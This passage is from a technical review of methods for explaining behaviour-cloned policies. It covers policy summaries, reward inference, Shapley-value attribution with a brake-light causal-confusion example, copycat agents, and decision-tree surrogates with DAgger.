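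Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary in three simulated domains. In a 9 by 9 gridworld, five types of tile carried rewards of 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100, and a planner computed the best policy. A Pac-Man agent on a 6 by 7 board headed for the nearest food it could reach without meeting the ghost. In an HIV simulator, an agent trained by reinforcement learning read six biomarkers and decided whether to give a patient one, both or neither of two drugs.

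When each reader was given the summaries built for it, the goal-inferring reader was more accurate in the gridworld, and the imitating reader was more accurate in Pac-Man and the HIV task. In most cases a summary worked best for the reader it was built for. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the gridworld comparison was somewhat lopsided, because the goal-inferring reader could represent the policy perfectly while the imitating reader lacked important spatial information.

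The study then recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary, which showed either 12 states of the HIV task or 24 states of the gridworld. After three practice questions, they predicted the agent's action in nine other states.

| Task | Summary built for | Participants | Mean accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitation | 37 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
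| HIV | goal inference | 35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Gridworld | imitation | 36 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | goal inference | 39 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Afterwards, the participants explained how they had made their predictions. In the HIV task, 78% described something like imitation, such as matching a patient's blood test to the most similar one in the summary. Only one person described inferring a goal. The imitation summaries suited this approach and had a statistically significant advantage.

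The choice of test questions may have exaggerated that advantage. Lage and colleagues picked nine states in which a mismatched summary would hurt the simulated readers. On those nine, the imitating reader's accuracy fell from 0.67 with a matched summary to 0.33 with a mismatched one. Across all unseen HIV states, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.76. People might also have shown a smaller gap on a random sample of patients.

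In the gridworld, the type of summary did not significantly affect prediction accuracy, but the way participants reasoned apparently did. The 20 who described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation. The remaining answers were too vague to classify.

This is the study's best evidence for explaining policies by goals, but it is weak evidence about cause. Nobody assigned participants to a way of reasoning, so those who spotted a goal may simply have been more careful or better at puzzles. The groups were also small. The gridworld agent did plan its way to valuable tiles, so looking for a goal was the right approach. Even so, some participants inferred the wrong goal, thinking the agent was heading for the centre of the screen although the instructions said it navigated only by tile colour.

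Lage and colleagues' HIV result is encouraging for people who have to explain a clone, although the study did not test one. The HIV agent's policy came from a reward, yet most participants reasoned by similarity and did better with a summary designed for that kind of reasoning. Lage and colleagues suspect that people turn to imitation in unfamiliar domains. An imitation summary needs only the policy's states and actions, so it can be built for a clone too.

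The gridworld result is more worrying. If inferring the goal does cause better predictions in navigation tasks, people lose that benefit whenever a clone has no stable goal to infer. They may also be misled if a clone follows sensible routes where it had demonstrations but wanders elsewhere. Clips of the sensible routes will suggest a goal, and people who infer it will make confident but wrong predictions about the rest of the clone's behaviour.

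### Newer ways to summarise a policy

Later methods give the reader a larger part. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein, in a paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), choose examples according to what the user already believes. They represent the user's beliefs as a sample of n possible reward functions Rᵢ and give each potential example the score

$$R_E(s,a) = \frac{P(a \mid s, R^*)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} P(a \mid s, R_i)}$$

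where R* is the agent's true reward. If the true reward gives an action a probability of 0.9 and the user's beliefs give it 0.3 on average, the score is 3. An action the user already expects with probability 0.9 scores only 1. The summary therefore concentrates on what would surprise this particular user.

The numerator depends on a true reward, which a clone lacks, but the clone's own action probability could replace it. Habits the user already expects would then score low, however consistent they are, which would avoid part of the problem with entropy. Using the score would still require assuming that the user thinks in terms of rewards. Choudhury and colleagues report better simulated inference in a gridworld with three goals and leave studies with people to future work.

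*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) lets users search a library of recorded clips of the agent. A user describes a situation through drop-down menus, and the system translates the description into temporal logic and retrieves matching clips. In a highway simulation, a user might ask to see the agent move from lane 1 to lane 4, and then ask again for cases in which it stays behind another car throughout. In the game Frogger, the agent sometimes hopped backwards for no apparent reason, and a user could search for every recorded instance of this with a clear road ahead.

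In one study, laypeople managed to write and understand such queries. In another, participants with some knowledge of AI found faults in agents more successfully with the system than with a fixed summary. Amitai and colleagues treat the agent as a black box, so the system should work unmodified for clones, as long as the library contains recordings of the clone and not only of its demonstrator. However, users have to form a general description of the agent's behaviour from the clips themselves, and can test it only against situations in the library.

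A language model can try to summarise a policy from logs of its actions. Admoni and colleagues logged 50 episodes from each of seven agents, translated the observations and actions into sentences, and had GPT-4 Turbo summarise each agent's behaviour. In their user study, participants preferred these summaries to clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that also favours variety, and identified agents at least as well from them. The method needs no Q-values, but the logs included the reward collected so far and the prompt described the agent's task, so it is not yet known how well the method would work for a cloned policy without that information.

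Two of the agents show why stating a goal may not be enough, even when it is correct. Both were meant to unlock a door in as few steps as possible. One could see everything in front of it, and the other only a 3 by 3 area. The first took about 20 steps on average and succeeded in 93% of episodes, while the second took about 44 and succeeded in 77%. "It tries to unlock the door quickly" fits both agents, so a useful summary also has to mention what the second agent cannot see.

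### Fitting a reward to a finished policy

If goals help readers, one option is to infer a reward function from the trained policy and explain that function. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this for a network that summarises news articles. They had trained it partly on ROUGE, a score based on how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

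They then trained a second network of the same design, the novice, to imitate the first. A third network, the discriminator, learned to tell the two apart, and its output served as the novice's reward. Finally, they ran the original network's summaries through the discriminator and looked for patterns in the rewards.

The patterns led to general statements, for example that the network prefers pronouns to nouns and that possessive words such as "whose" receive the highest rewards. A word's reward was most closely related to its frequency (normalised mutual information of 0.42), followed by its length (0.24) and its part of speech (0.20). Xie and colleagues conclude that length influences the network's decisions more than part of speech does. But mutual information measures association, and they did not test whether changing a word's length would change the network's choice.

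The novice provides a more direct test of the fitted reward, because it learned from that reward alone. If the reward captured what the original network does, the novice should behave similarly. It scored 14.21 on the single-word version of ROUGE, against 42.80 for the original. Xie and colleagues regard this as normal for the technique, and poor training may account for some of the gap, but the result gives little reason to think that the reward explains most of the network's behaviour. The known training reward included sharing words with the human summary, while the fitted reward yielded remarks about pronouns.

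*IR$^3$* (2026) fits a reward to the difference between two policies. It takes a language model before and after tuning on human feedback, and looks for a reward that would explain the change. The underlying assumption implies

$$R(x,\tau) = \beta\big[\log \pi_E(\tau \mid x) - \log \pi_0(\tau \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

where π₀ is the original model, π_E the tuned one, τ a response to the prompt x, β a scaling factor and Z(x) a constant for each prompt. If tuning raises the probability of a response from 0.02 to 0.08, the reward for it is log 4, or about 1.39, when β is 1 and we ignore the constant. In practice, a separate network learns the reward by picking out the tuned model's response from among several by the original.

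A team could make the same comparison for a robot model before and after fine-tuning it on demonstrations. This might show what the demonstrations changed, but would leave out any behaviour both versions share. The result would still be a function of the two policies' probabilities, which somebody would have to put into words. *IR$^3$* acknowledges that other rewards would fit the same policy.

Fitting rewards to real drivers is closer to explaining a clone, because nobody knows the drivers' reward functions. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, did this using overhead recordings of traffic. For each decision, they simulated the other actions a driver could have taken and gave higher rewards to outcomes closer to what actually happened. They then used linear regression to estimate weights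 for five factors: changing lanes, keeping a safe distance, driving faster, driving slower and avoiding collisions.

With these weights, they could test whether one car had influenced another by simulating the scene without the first car's manoeuvre and checking whether the second car's best plan changed. This can support an explanation such as "the red car's overtaking made the green car slow down, because the green car prioritises safety". On 115 highway scenes, the method identified 83.5% of the true links between cars. Its F1 score, which combines this rate with precision, was 0.768, slightly lower than that of an earlier method of theirs that did not use rewards.

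These numbers measure how well the method detects influence between cars. Nobody asked the drivers about their motives, so the numbers don't show whether the weights match them. Howard and colleagues warn that if the list of factors omits something a driver cares about, the regression may attribute its effect to another factor. In one case the simulated car veered off the road, probably in part because none of the five factors rewarded staying in lane.

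Each set of weights also applies to only one decision at one moment. Howard and colleagues chose this to capture momentary lapses of judgement, but it means a reward can be a purely local explanation. To explain a whole policy, one set of weights would have to predict its decisions across many scenes.

### When the reward itself needs explaining

Many methods that infer rewards store them in neural networks, which may be as hard to understand as the policy. Wehner and colleagues tried to explain one such reward by showing the reader pairs of short trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward for each. For example, if a car earns an average of 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the reader may guess that the reward penalises swerving.

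Researchers tested the idea in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They first inferred a reward from 1,000 expert trajectories, then generated pairs of trajectories to explain it. A neural network, standing in for the human reader, learned from 800 pairs using 46 hand-written features. It then had to predict the rewards of trajectories it had not seen.

The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards was at most 0.60, which leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the learned reward was noisy and often differed between situations that looked alike. They tested one reward function in one environment, and a person might learn more or less from the same pairs. For a clone, any such loss would add to the errors made in fitting the reward to the clone.

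A more promising approach is to infer the reward as code, which a person can inspect and run. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used language models in an evolutionary search for short reward programs that account for expert trajectories. New policies trained on these programs performed well in simulated robot control, gridworlds and Android phone tasks, which is evidence that the programs capture what those tasks require. These results do not show whether such a program also describes an existing clone. One could test this by comparing the clone's actions in new states with those of a policy trained on the program.

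A reward function written in readable code doesn't make the resulting behaviour easy to understand. *POETREE* (2022), which trains decision trees to imitate experts directly, argues that inferring a reward and then running reinforcement learning on it still produces an uninterpretable policy. Someone who understands every line of a driving reward would still need to run a planner, or work through the consequences by hand, to predict which way the car will turn at the next junction.

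## Feature attribution: which inputs drive each action

*Feature attribution* scores each input to a policy by how much it contributed to an output. It needs no reward function or planner, so an analyst can apply it directly to a clone. For a driving clone, the inputs might be camera pixels or measurements such as speed, and the output might be a steering angle or a probability of braking.

Even so, researchers have mostly used feature attribution on agents trained with rewards. The survey *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) found only a few studies that explain driving policies trained by imitation. In an early study, Cultrera and colleagues gave a simulated driver an attention model, which weights regions of the image, to show which parts of the scene influenced the driver's predictions.

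### A car that watches its own brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a kind of fault that attribution ought to catch. Two clones learn to drive from the same recordings, but one is trained on images with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both clones fit the recordings well, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

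Suppose a recorded run has 200 steps. An obstacle appears at step 91, and the driver brakes from then until step 110. The brake light shows whether the driver braked at the previous step, so it is on from step 92 to step 111. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on differs from the driver's actions only at step 91, when the driver starts braking, and at step 111, just after the driver stops braking, so it is 99% accurate on the recording. When the policy drives alone, the light is off at the start and only braking can turn it on, so the car never brakes, even for an obstacle.

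Testing the policy on more recordings would not reveal the fault, because each braking manoeuvre adds only two errors. A policy that brakes for obstacles would be 100% accurate, so training favours it, but only slightly. A lamp in a fixed place may also be much easier for a network to detect than an obstacle.

### Gradients, perturbations and Shapley values

*Gradient saliency* measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly. For an image, the analyst computes the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel and displays the sizes as a heat map. Take a less strict version of the faulty clone, which brakes with probability

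$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -4 + 7L + O$$

where L is 1 if the light is on and O is 1 if an obstacle is visible (both are otherwise 0). The derivative for each input is p(1 − p) times its weight. With the light on and an obstacle ahead, p is 0.98 and the derivatives are 0.12 for the light and 0.02 for the obstacle. If the light is off, p falls to 0.05, but the derivative for the light rises to 0.32. The light thus gets a higher score when it is off than when it is making the car brake. Gradients describe only small changes, and a confident policy hardly responds to those.

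*Perturbation* methods make a larger change, such as covering part of the image, and run the policy again. Switching the light off lowers the braking probability by 0.93, while removing the obstacle lowers it by 0.03. This gives a clearer answer, but changing one input at a time can miss inputs when any one of them is enough to cause the action. If a policy brakes for either the light or the obstacle and both are present, removing just one makes no difference, so both score zero.

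*Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority, but no party has one alone. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the second to join always creates the majority. Each party is equally likely to be second, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with 2 seats.

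For a policy, the inputs take the place of the parties:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

F is the set of all inputs, and v(C) is the policy's output when only the inputs in C are known. The bracket is the change in output when input i also becomes known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in C come before i. The scores add up to the difference between the output with all inputs known and the output with none known. An input that never affects v scores zero, and two inputs that always make the same difference get equal scores. Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies these conditions and also the condition that when two functions v are added, each input's scores add too.

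Consider the strict version of the faulty policy, which brakes if and only if the light is on, at step 100, when the light is on and the obstacle is visible. When an input is unknown, we can draw its value at random from the recorded run. The light is on in 20 of the 200 steps, so v is 0.1 when nothing is known and still 0.1 when only the obstacle is known. Once the light is known, v is 1. With two inputs, each ordering has a weight of one half:

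$$\phi_{\text{light}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0.1) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.1) = 0.9, \qquad \phi_{\text{obstacle}} = \tfrac12(0.1 - 0.1) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$$

The car is braking in front of an obstacle, as it should, but the obstacle has no influence on its action. The analyst has found this fault without using a reward function or letting the car drive. Larger problems need approximations because n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations, which is over a million for 20 inputs.

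### Inputs that occur together

This clear result depends on how we fill in the unknown inputs. Beechey and colleagues describe another common choice, which is to draw them only from cases that match the known inputs. The light is on in 19 of the 20 steps with an obstacle, so v is now 0.95 when only the obstacle is known. The scores at step 100 change a great deal:

| Policy | Unknown inputs drawn from | Light | Obstacle |
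|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes when the light is on | all steps | 0.900 | 0 |
| Brakes when the light is on | matching steps | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Brakes for obstacles | all steps | 0 | 0.900 |
| Brakes for obstacles | matching steps | 0.425 | 0.475 |

Drawing from matching steps makes the dangerous car and the safe one look almost the same. Both methods are calculated correctly, but drawing from all steps measures which inputs the policy's output depends on, while drawing from matching steps measures how much knowing each input helps predict that output. In the recordings, the lamp is nearly always lit when there is an obstacle, so knowing there is an obstacle is very useful for predicting the output, even for a policy that ignores obstacles.

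Drawing from all steps is better for finding such faults, but it gives the policy unusual combinations of inputs. For example, only one of the 200 recorded steps has an obstacle with the light off. Images have the same problem. If an analyst covers a pedestrian with a grey square, the picture is unlike any in the demonstrations, and the clone may be reacting to the square rather than to the pedestrian's absence.

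But a combination that is rare in the recordings may be common when the clone drives. Every braking manoeuvre begins with an obstacle ahead and the light off, and the faulty clone only ever meets obstacles with the light off. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, draw matching states from those that the policy itself visits. For the faulty clone, the light would then be off in every state and every score would be zero. These scores would correctly indicate that neither input affects the clone's actions on its own trips, but would not explain why it never brakes.

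### Scores for actions and scores for returns

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain about a reinforcement learning agent: its actions, the return it collects, and its predictions of that return. A cloned policy outputs only actions, so attribution can show which inputs change its actions but not how those inputs affect the return.

At the railway crossing, suppose that a train is coming on one trip in ten, and that driving on has a Q-value of −100 with a train and 6 without. The average Q-value is −4.6, so if the train is the only unknown input, its score when a train is coming is −100 − (−4.6) = −95.4. Suppose also that a shop hangs out a flag on one trip in ten, and that the driver turns left when the flag is out and right otherwise. The flag determines which way the driver turns, but its score for the Q-value of turning left is 0 because the two streets are equally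 fast.

A clone that has copied both habits perfectly waits with probability 1 when there is a train and 0 when there isn't. The average is 0.1, so the train's score for waiting is 0.9. The same calculation gives the flag a score of 0.9 for turning left. As with entropy, the harmless habit looks as important as the one that prevents a collision.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, points out that attribution to predicted returns explains the value function as a predictor, not the agent's performance. An agent that could not detect the train would act differently, but the value function still predicts returns under the original policy. To measure an input's effect on performance, an analyst has to consider how the agent would act without it. An analyst can do this with a clone by hiding an input, letting the clone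 drive and counting collisions, which requires a measure of success but not a training reward.

### Causal confusion and copycats

De Haan and colleagues tested whether faults like the one in the brake-light example occur in practice. They used two control tasks, MountainCar (driving a car up a hill) and a simulated hopping robot, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the clone's input included the expert's previous action, shown in the Atari games as a symbol on the screen. In the other, the Atari images had no symbol, and random noise replaced the previous action in the control tasks. The networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations in both conditions.

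All the clones had near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. When run in the environment, those given the previous action as an input needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward as the others, or never reached it. In Pong, these clones predicted the expert's moves better than the others but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues from a realistic video game. A clone given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The results varied widely, and worse driving with more information is only a symptom of causal confusion. The Atari and control experiments are better evidence of the cause because the researchers added the misleading input themselves.

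Their remedy resembles attribution, but it scores each input by its effect on total reward. They trained one network with random sets of inputs masked, so that it could act as a separate policy for each set. They then ran it with different masks and used the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs to keep. In MountainCar and the hopping task, the method found the correct inputs and approached the performance of the unconfused clones within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the printed symbol.

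The alternative to using rewards was to ask the expert what to do in states where the masked policies disagreed. This worked in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games. Both approaches needed information from outside the original demonstrations to decide which inputs mattered. The return supplied that information without describing the policy, so a reward can be useful for testing an explanation of a policy even when it doesn't explain the policy itself.

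Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied a common form of the problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. A car waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the driver sets off, but if it drove the car itself, it would wait forever. A network can work out the last action from two successive observations, even if no lamp displays it.

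Researchers trained clones on six simulated robots, giving each clone the joint positions from the last two steps. To detect copying of past actions, they trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. The clones' actions were more predictable than the expert's in every task. For the hopping robot, the network's mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Clones with a larger gap in predictability tended to earn less reward, and some clones for a running robot never started to move.

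Wen and colleagues then trained the clones to discard information about the previous action, except where it also helped to predict the next one. This raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, though the expert earned 2,428. Removing the earlier observation entirely gave worse results than ordinary cloning in five of the six tasks, because clones that saw only the current positions could not tell how fast the robot was moving. Wen and colleagues did not yet see a significant improvement with images.

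### When the cause is missing from the data

In the brake-light example, the clone has the right input but uses the wrong one. The demonstrations may also leave out something that influenced the expert, like the date at junction A. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning from its own actions avoids this problem, because it has access to everything it based them on. Their example of the problem is a driver who reacts to the tail light of the car in front, while the learner's data contain only the speeds and positions of other cars.

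Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, add noise that neither the expert nor the learner can observe. In their example, an airline's experts set profit margins using knowledge of seasons and events. The ticket prices also reflect fluctuating operating costs, which the experts do not know at the time. If h is the history of states and prices up to now, cloning learns

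$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t]$$

where π_h is the best estimate of the experts' decision from that history and u is the cost noise. The last term is not zero, because past prices carry traces of the costs, so the clone treats some of the noise as part of the pricing policy. Attribution might then give yesterday's price a high score. That would be true of the clone but misleading about how the experts set their margins.

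Shao and colleagues assume that the noise fades after a known number of steps, so they use only the older part of the history to separate the two terms. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods in a toy version of the pricing task and in simulated control tasks.

In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) tested larger problems, including one in which a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze. The expert knows which way its body is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, so an ordinary clone learns to follow it and walks into walls when the wind changes. Imitation methods that ignored this problem had a success rate close to zero in the large maze.

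Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram to choose which inputs, such as the compass, to remove before training. Without them, cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, where successful runs took about 300 steps. It reached 71.2% in the large maze, where they took about 700 steps, and only 30.8% on a humanoid task of more than 1,000 steps. Small errors accumulated until the robot reached places that the demonstrations did not cover.

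These failures limit what we can conclude from attribution. A clone that never receives the compass reading cannot misuse it, so an inspector looking for misleading inputs would find nothing wrong. On the longest task, however, that clone still failed far more often than the expert. Tagor and colleagues' methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, but they are not plain cloning, because they also learn from the robot's own attempts and estimate Q-values.

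### Local and global attribution in xGAIL

In *xGAIL*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried to explain an imitation policy both locally and globally. They used data from 17,877 taxis in Shenzhen to model how drivers look for passengers. The policy received maps of the surrounding 15 by 15 grid cells, showing features such as pickups, traffic volume, speed and waiting time, and chose one of eight directions or stayed put. Pan and colleagues trained it by adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator supplies the reward, as in Xie and colleagues' work on news summaries, rather than by behaviour cloning. But their explanations focus on the policy network, and the same techniques could be applied to a clone.

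For the global explanation, they searched for the input that makes a chosen action most likely while staying close to the average recorded map:

$$O^*(a) = \arg\max_O \big\{\pi(a \mid O) + \lambda\,\text{Realness}(O)\big\}$$

Realness is the negative mean squared distance from the average map, and λ sets its weight. In one example, the chosen direction had a probability of 0.30 on a real map. Without the realness term, the search raised this to 0.98 but produced an implausible traffic map. Adding the term made the map look much more realistic, with a probability of 0.41.

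The local explanation came from covering random clusters of cells many times and recording how likely the policy was to choose the same action. Cells that tended to be visible when the probability was high got high scores. Covering the highest-scoring regions in all four maps lowered the probability more than covering other regions, so the scores identified influential parts of the input.

Pan and colleagues conclude that taxi drivers head for areas with many pickups, avoid heavy traffic and long waits, and avoid areas where traffic moves fast. The researchers suggest that fast roads are often motorways, which have no pedestrians to pick up. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from their knowledge of cities, since the scores only show that speed influences the choice. As evidence, they present maps for one direction at each of two locations.

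xGAIL's global method finds an ideal input for one action in one place. It shows what would make the policy most likely to go north-east from there, for example, but not what the policy does on the many input maps that are far from ideal. *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023), which scores training frames instead of inputs, also criticises xGAIL as limited to a specific problem and model.

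### Averaging the scores over many states

A more common way to build a global explanation from local ones is to average the scores from many states, but the average can hide an input that matters. In the faulty car example, if we draw unknown inputs from all steps, the light scores 0.9 in each of the 20 steps when it is on and −0.1 in each of the 180 steps when it is off. The average is zero, although the light determines everything the policy does. The positive and negative scores always cancel when a policy depends on a single input and we average over the same states from which we draw the unknown values.

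The average absolute score is 0.18, but this depends on how often the light is on in the recordings. If the light is on in a share q of the steps, the average is 2q(1 − q). For the same policy, the average is 0.02 in motorway driving with the light on 1% of the time, and 0.5 in stop-and-go traffic with the light on half the time. On the faulty car's own trips, the light never comes on, so the average is zero again.

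Ignoring the signs also discards the direction of the effect. A car that brakes only for obstacles and a car that brakes except when there is an obstacle get scores of the same size in every state. A ranking would put the obstacle first for both, so a reader couldn't tell which car brakes for obstacles. Li and colleagues argue that Shapley values can build trust if they cover enough states, but do not enable users to reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour. They and *ReShap* (2026) therefore use the scores to build simpler policies that people can read.

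An inspector may not need predictions, though. In the recorded run, the light's attribution has an average size of 0.18 and the obstacle's has an average size of 0. These averages describe the car's behaviour poorly, but they are a good reason not to release the car, because a driving policy that doesn't respond to obstacles is faulty whatever its goal. The obstacle's average would be zero in any other recording too, because an input that has no effect on the policy scores zero in every state, as long as we draw the unknown inputs independently.

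This defence works best when the misleading input is separate from the useful ones. A copycat policy that receives two camera frames may recover its last action from the difference between them, but the same difference shows how fast the car in front is moving. A heat map that highlights the earlier frame could therefore come from a policy that copies its last action or one that responds to the car in front. Wen and colleagues' test of how predictable a policy's actions are would be more informative here and applies to the whole policy, but it does not identify the input responsible.

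The inspector also has to know what the inputs mean. One clone might brake when the dashboard light comes on, and another when the tail light of the car in front comes on. Both lights could get an attribution score of 0.9, and both would appear on a heat map as a small red lamp. To tell that only the first clone is dangerous, the inspector has to know that the dashboard light comes on because the clone's own car is braking.

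## Surrogate models and extracted rules

Attribution scores show which inputs influence a policy's action, but not which action it will take. A *surrogate model* is a simpler policy, such as a decision tree or a linear formula, that an analyst fits to the original policy's actions. It gives an action for every state, so a reader can use it to predict what the original policy will do even in states that nobody has recorded, though the predictions may be wrong.

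Fitting a surrogate to a clone is itself behaviour cloning, with the clone as the demonstrator. The surrogate can therefore differ from the clone in the same ways that a clone can differ from the driver it imitates. The main practical difference is that an analyst can easily run a clone on millions of states, while a driver can label only a limited number of situations.

### From recorded states to rules

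The usual procedure treats the network as a black box. The analyst collects states, runs the policy on each one, and fits a decision tree to the resulting state-action pairs. *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Stieger, 2025) uses the standard CART algorithm, which looks for the thresholds that best separate the actions. CART measures how mixed the actions are in a group of states by the Gini index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share of states in the group with action i. The index is 0 if the policy takes the same action in every state of the group.

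Suppose we run a driving clone on 100 states and it brakes in 30 of them, so the index is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. In 40 of the states there is an obstacle less than 20 metres ahead, and the clone brakes in 28 of these. It brakes in only 2 of the other 60. A split at 20 metres therefore gives two groups with indices of 0.42 and 0.06, or 0.21 on average when weighted by size. CART tries the possible thresholds on every input, keeps the one with the lowest average, and repeats the search within each group. Say it next splits the 40 states with a close obstacle by speed. Above 2 metres per second the clone brakes in 27 of 28 states, and otherwise in 1 of 12. Each path through the tree now gives a rule:

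- If the nearest obstacle is at least 20 metres away, do not brake.
- If it is closer and the car is moving faster than 2 metres per second, brake.
- If it is closer and the car is moving at 2 metres per second or slower, do not brake.

The tree disagrees with the clone in 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 states, so its fidelity is 96%. Stieger measures fidelity on states not used to fit the tree, because a tree with enough branches can memorise the states it was fitted to.

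The last rule should worry an inspector, since it suggests that the car may roll slowly into an obstacle. An attribution score for speed would not have revealed this risk. But the 12 slow states might all come from queues in which the car in front was pulling away. In that case, the rule would summarise those states accurately but still be a poor guide to what the clone does in front of a wall.

### What a high fidelity can hide

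A surrogate with high fidelity can still be badly misleading, as the faulty clone that brakes only when its dashboard light is on shows. Suppose the analyst gives the tree the positions of obstacles but not the state of the light. On the recorded run, the rule "brake when an obstacle is visible" matches the clone in 198 of the 200 steps, a fidelity of 99%. But the clone never brakes when it drives by itself, so the rule is wrong whenever an obstacle is visible on those trips. The analyst could discover this by collecting states from the clone's own trips instead of the driver's.

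Even on the clone's own trips, agreement per step can overstate how well the surrogate matches the clone over a whole run. If the surrogate agrees with the clone in 99% of steps, and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing no disagreement. For nine runs in ten to contain no disagreement, the agreement per step would have to be about 99.9%. Real disagreements tend to cluster in difficult situations, so more runs contain none than this calculation suggests.

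Many disagreements between an extracted tree and its agent do no harm. Stieger trained agents by reinforcement learning on three simulated control tasks and extracted decision trees with up to five levels of questions. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, trees extracted from one type of agent had a fidelity of about 94%, meaning they agreed with the agent in that share of states. A successful run lasts at least 475 steps, so we would expect nearly 30 disagreements in each, yet the trees succeeded in over 80% of runs. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, fidelity was about 70% and the trees almost never landed safely. The trees for MountainCar had a fidelity above 95% but succeeded less often than those CartPole trees. Fidelity counts every disagreement equally, but the outcome of a run depends on where the disagreements occur.

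### How errors accumulate

A short calculation shows how much damage early errors can do. Suppose a run has T steps and a policy can lose at most one point per step, for example for being off the road. Any cost of this kind will do, whether or not anyone used it in training. While the surrogate is in states that the clone would also reach, it makes an error with probability ε per step. After its first error it may be somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case it loses a point at every step from then on. An error at step t then costs T − t + 1 points, so the expected extra loss is at most

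$$\varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The quadratic error bound for behaviour cloning is often simplified to εT². If ε is 0.001, the unsimplified bound is about 5 points for 100 steps and about 20 for 200. It applies equally to a clone's losses relative to its demonstrator.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published *DAgger* (dataset aggregation) in 2011 to reduce this problem. The analyst first fits a surrogate to the clone's runs, then runs the surrogate and records what the clone would have done in each state it reaches. The analyst adds these states and the clone's actions to the data, fits a new surrogate and repeats. The training data then include states that follow an error, so the surrogate can learn how the clone would act in them.

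Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, state the resulting bound as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\varepsilon + \tilde O(1)$$

J is the expected total cost, π* the policy being imitated and π̂ the surrogate. The error rate ε now refers to states that the surrogates visit during training, and the last term is a remainder that hardly grows with T. The number u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if π* takes over afterwards. If π* can always limit this damage to 3 points, the middle term for ε = 0.001 is 0.3 points in 100 steps and 0.6 in 200. But if one error can ruin the rest of the run, u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. The guarantee also doesn't strictly cover decision trees, because the proof requires a convex loss function and theirs isn't convex.

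*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) found that DAgger produced better surrogates than plain cloning on both classic control tasks and simulated robots.

When the policy being explained is a clone, DAgger can use it to label every state the surrogate reaches, which would exhaust a human demonstrator. However, the demonstrations may contain few recoveries from errors, so the clone's labels may be poor in the states that follow an error. A surrogate meant to explain the clone should copy those labels anyway, but u will be large, and small errors in the surrogate can still lead to a very different trajectory. DAgger also needs a simulator or a safe place to run the surrogate. Stieger had neither for the building ventilation controller he studied, so he could only fit a tree to recorded data.

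### Where the reward comes back in

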